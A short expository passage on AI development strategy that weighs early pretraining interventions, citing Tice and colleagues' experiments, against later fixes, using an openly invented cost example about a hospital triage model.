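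Some evidence suggests that intervening early in an AI's development can be effective. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, a small share of pretraining text about well-behaved AI made a large difference that lasted through post-training. But the experiments did not compare this with putting the same resources into better post-training, so they don't establish that intervening early is the better choice.

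The number of users can matter more than any general multiplier. Suppose the triage vendor would spend $200,000 to add dialysis patients to its data, while each hospital could introduce the nurse-first rule for $5,000. On these invented figures, the early fix is cheaper if more than 40 hospitals use the model. If each hospital discovers the problem only after a patient has been harmed, the early fix is worth paying for with far fewer hospitals.
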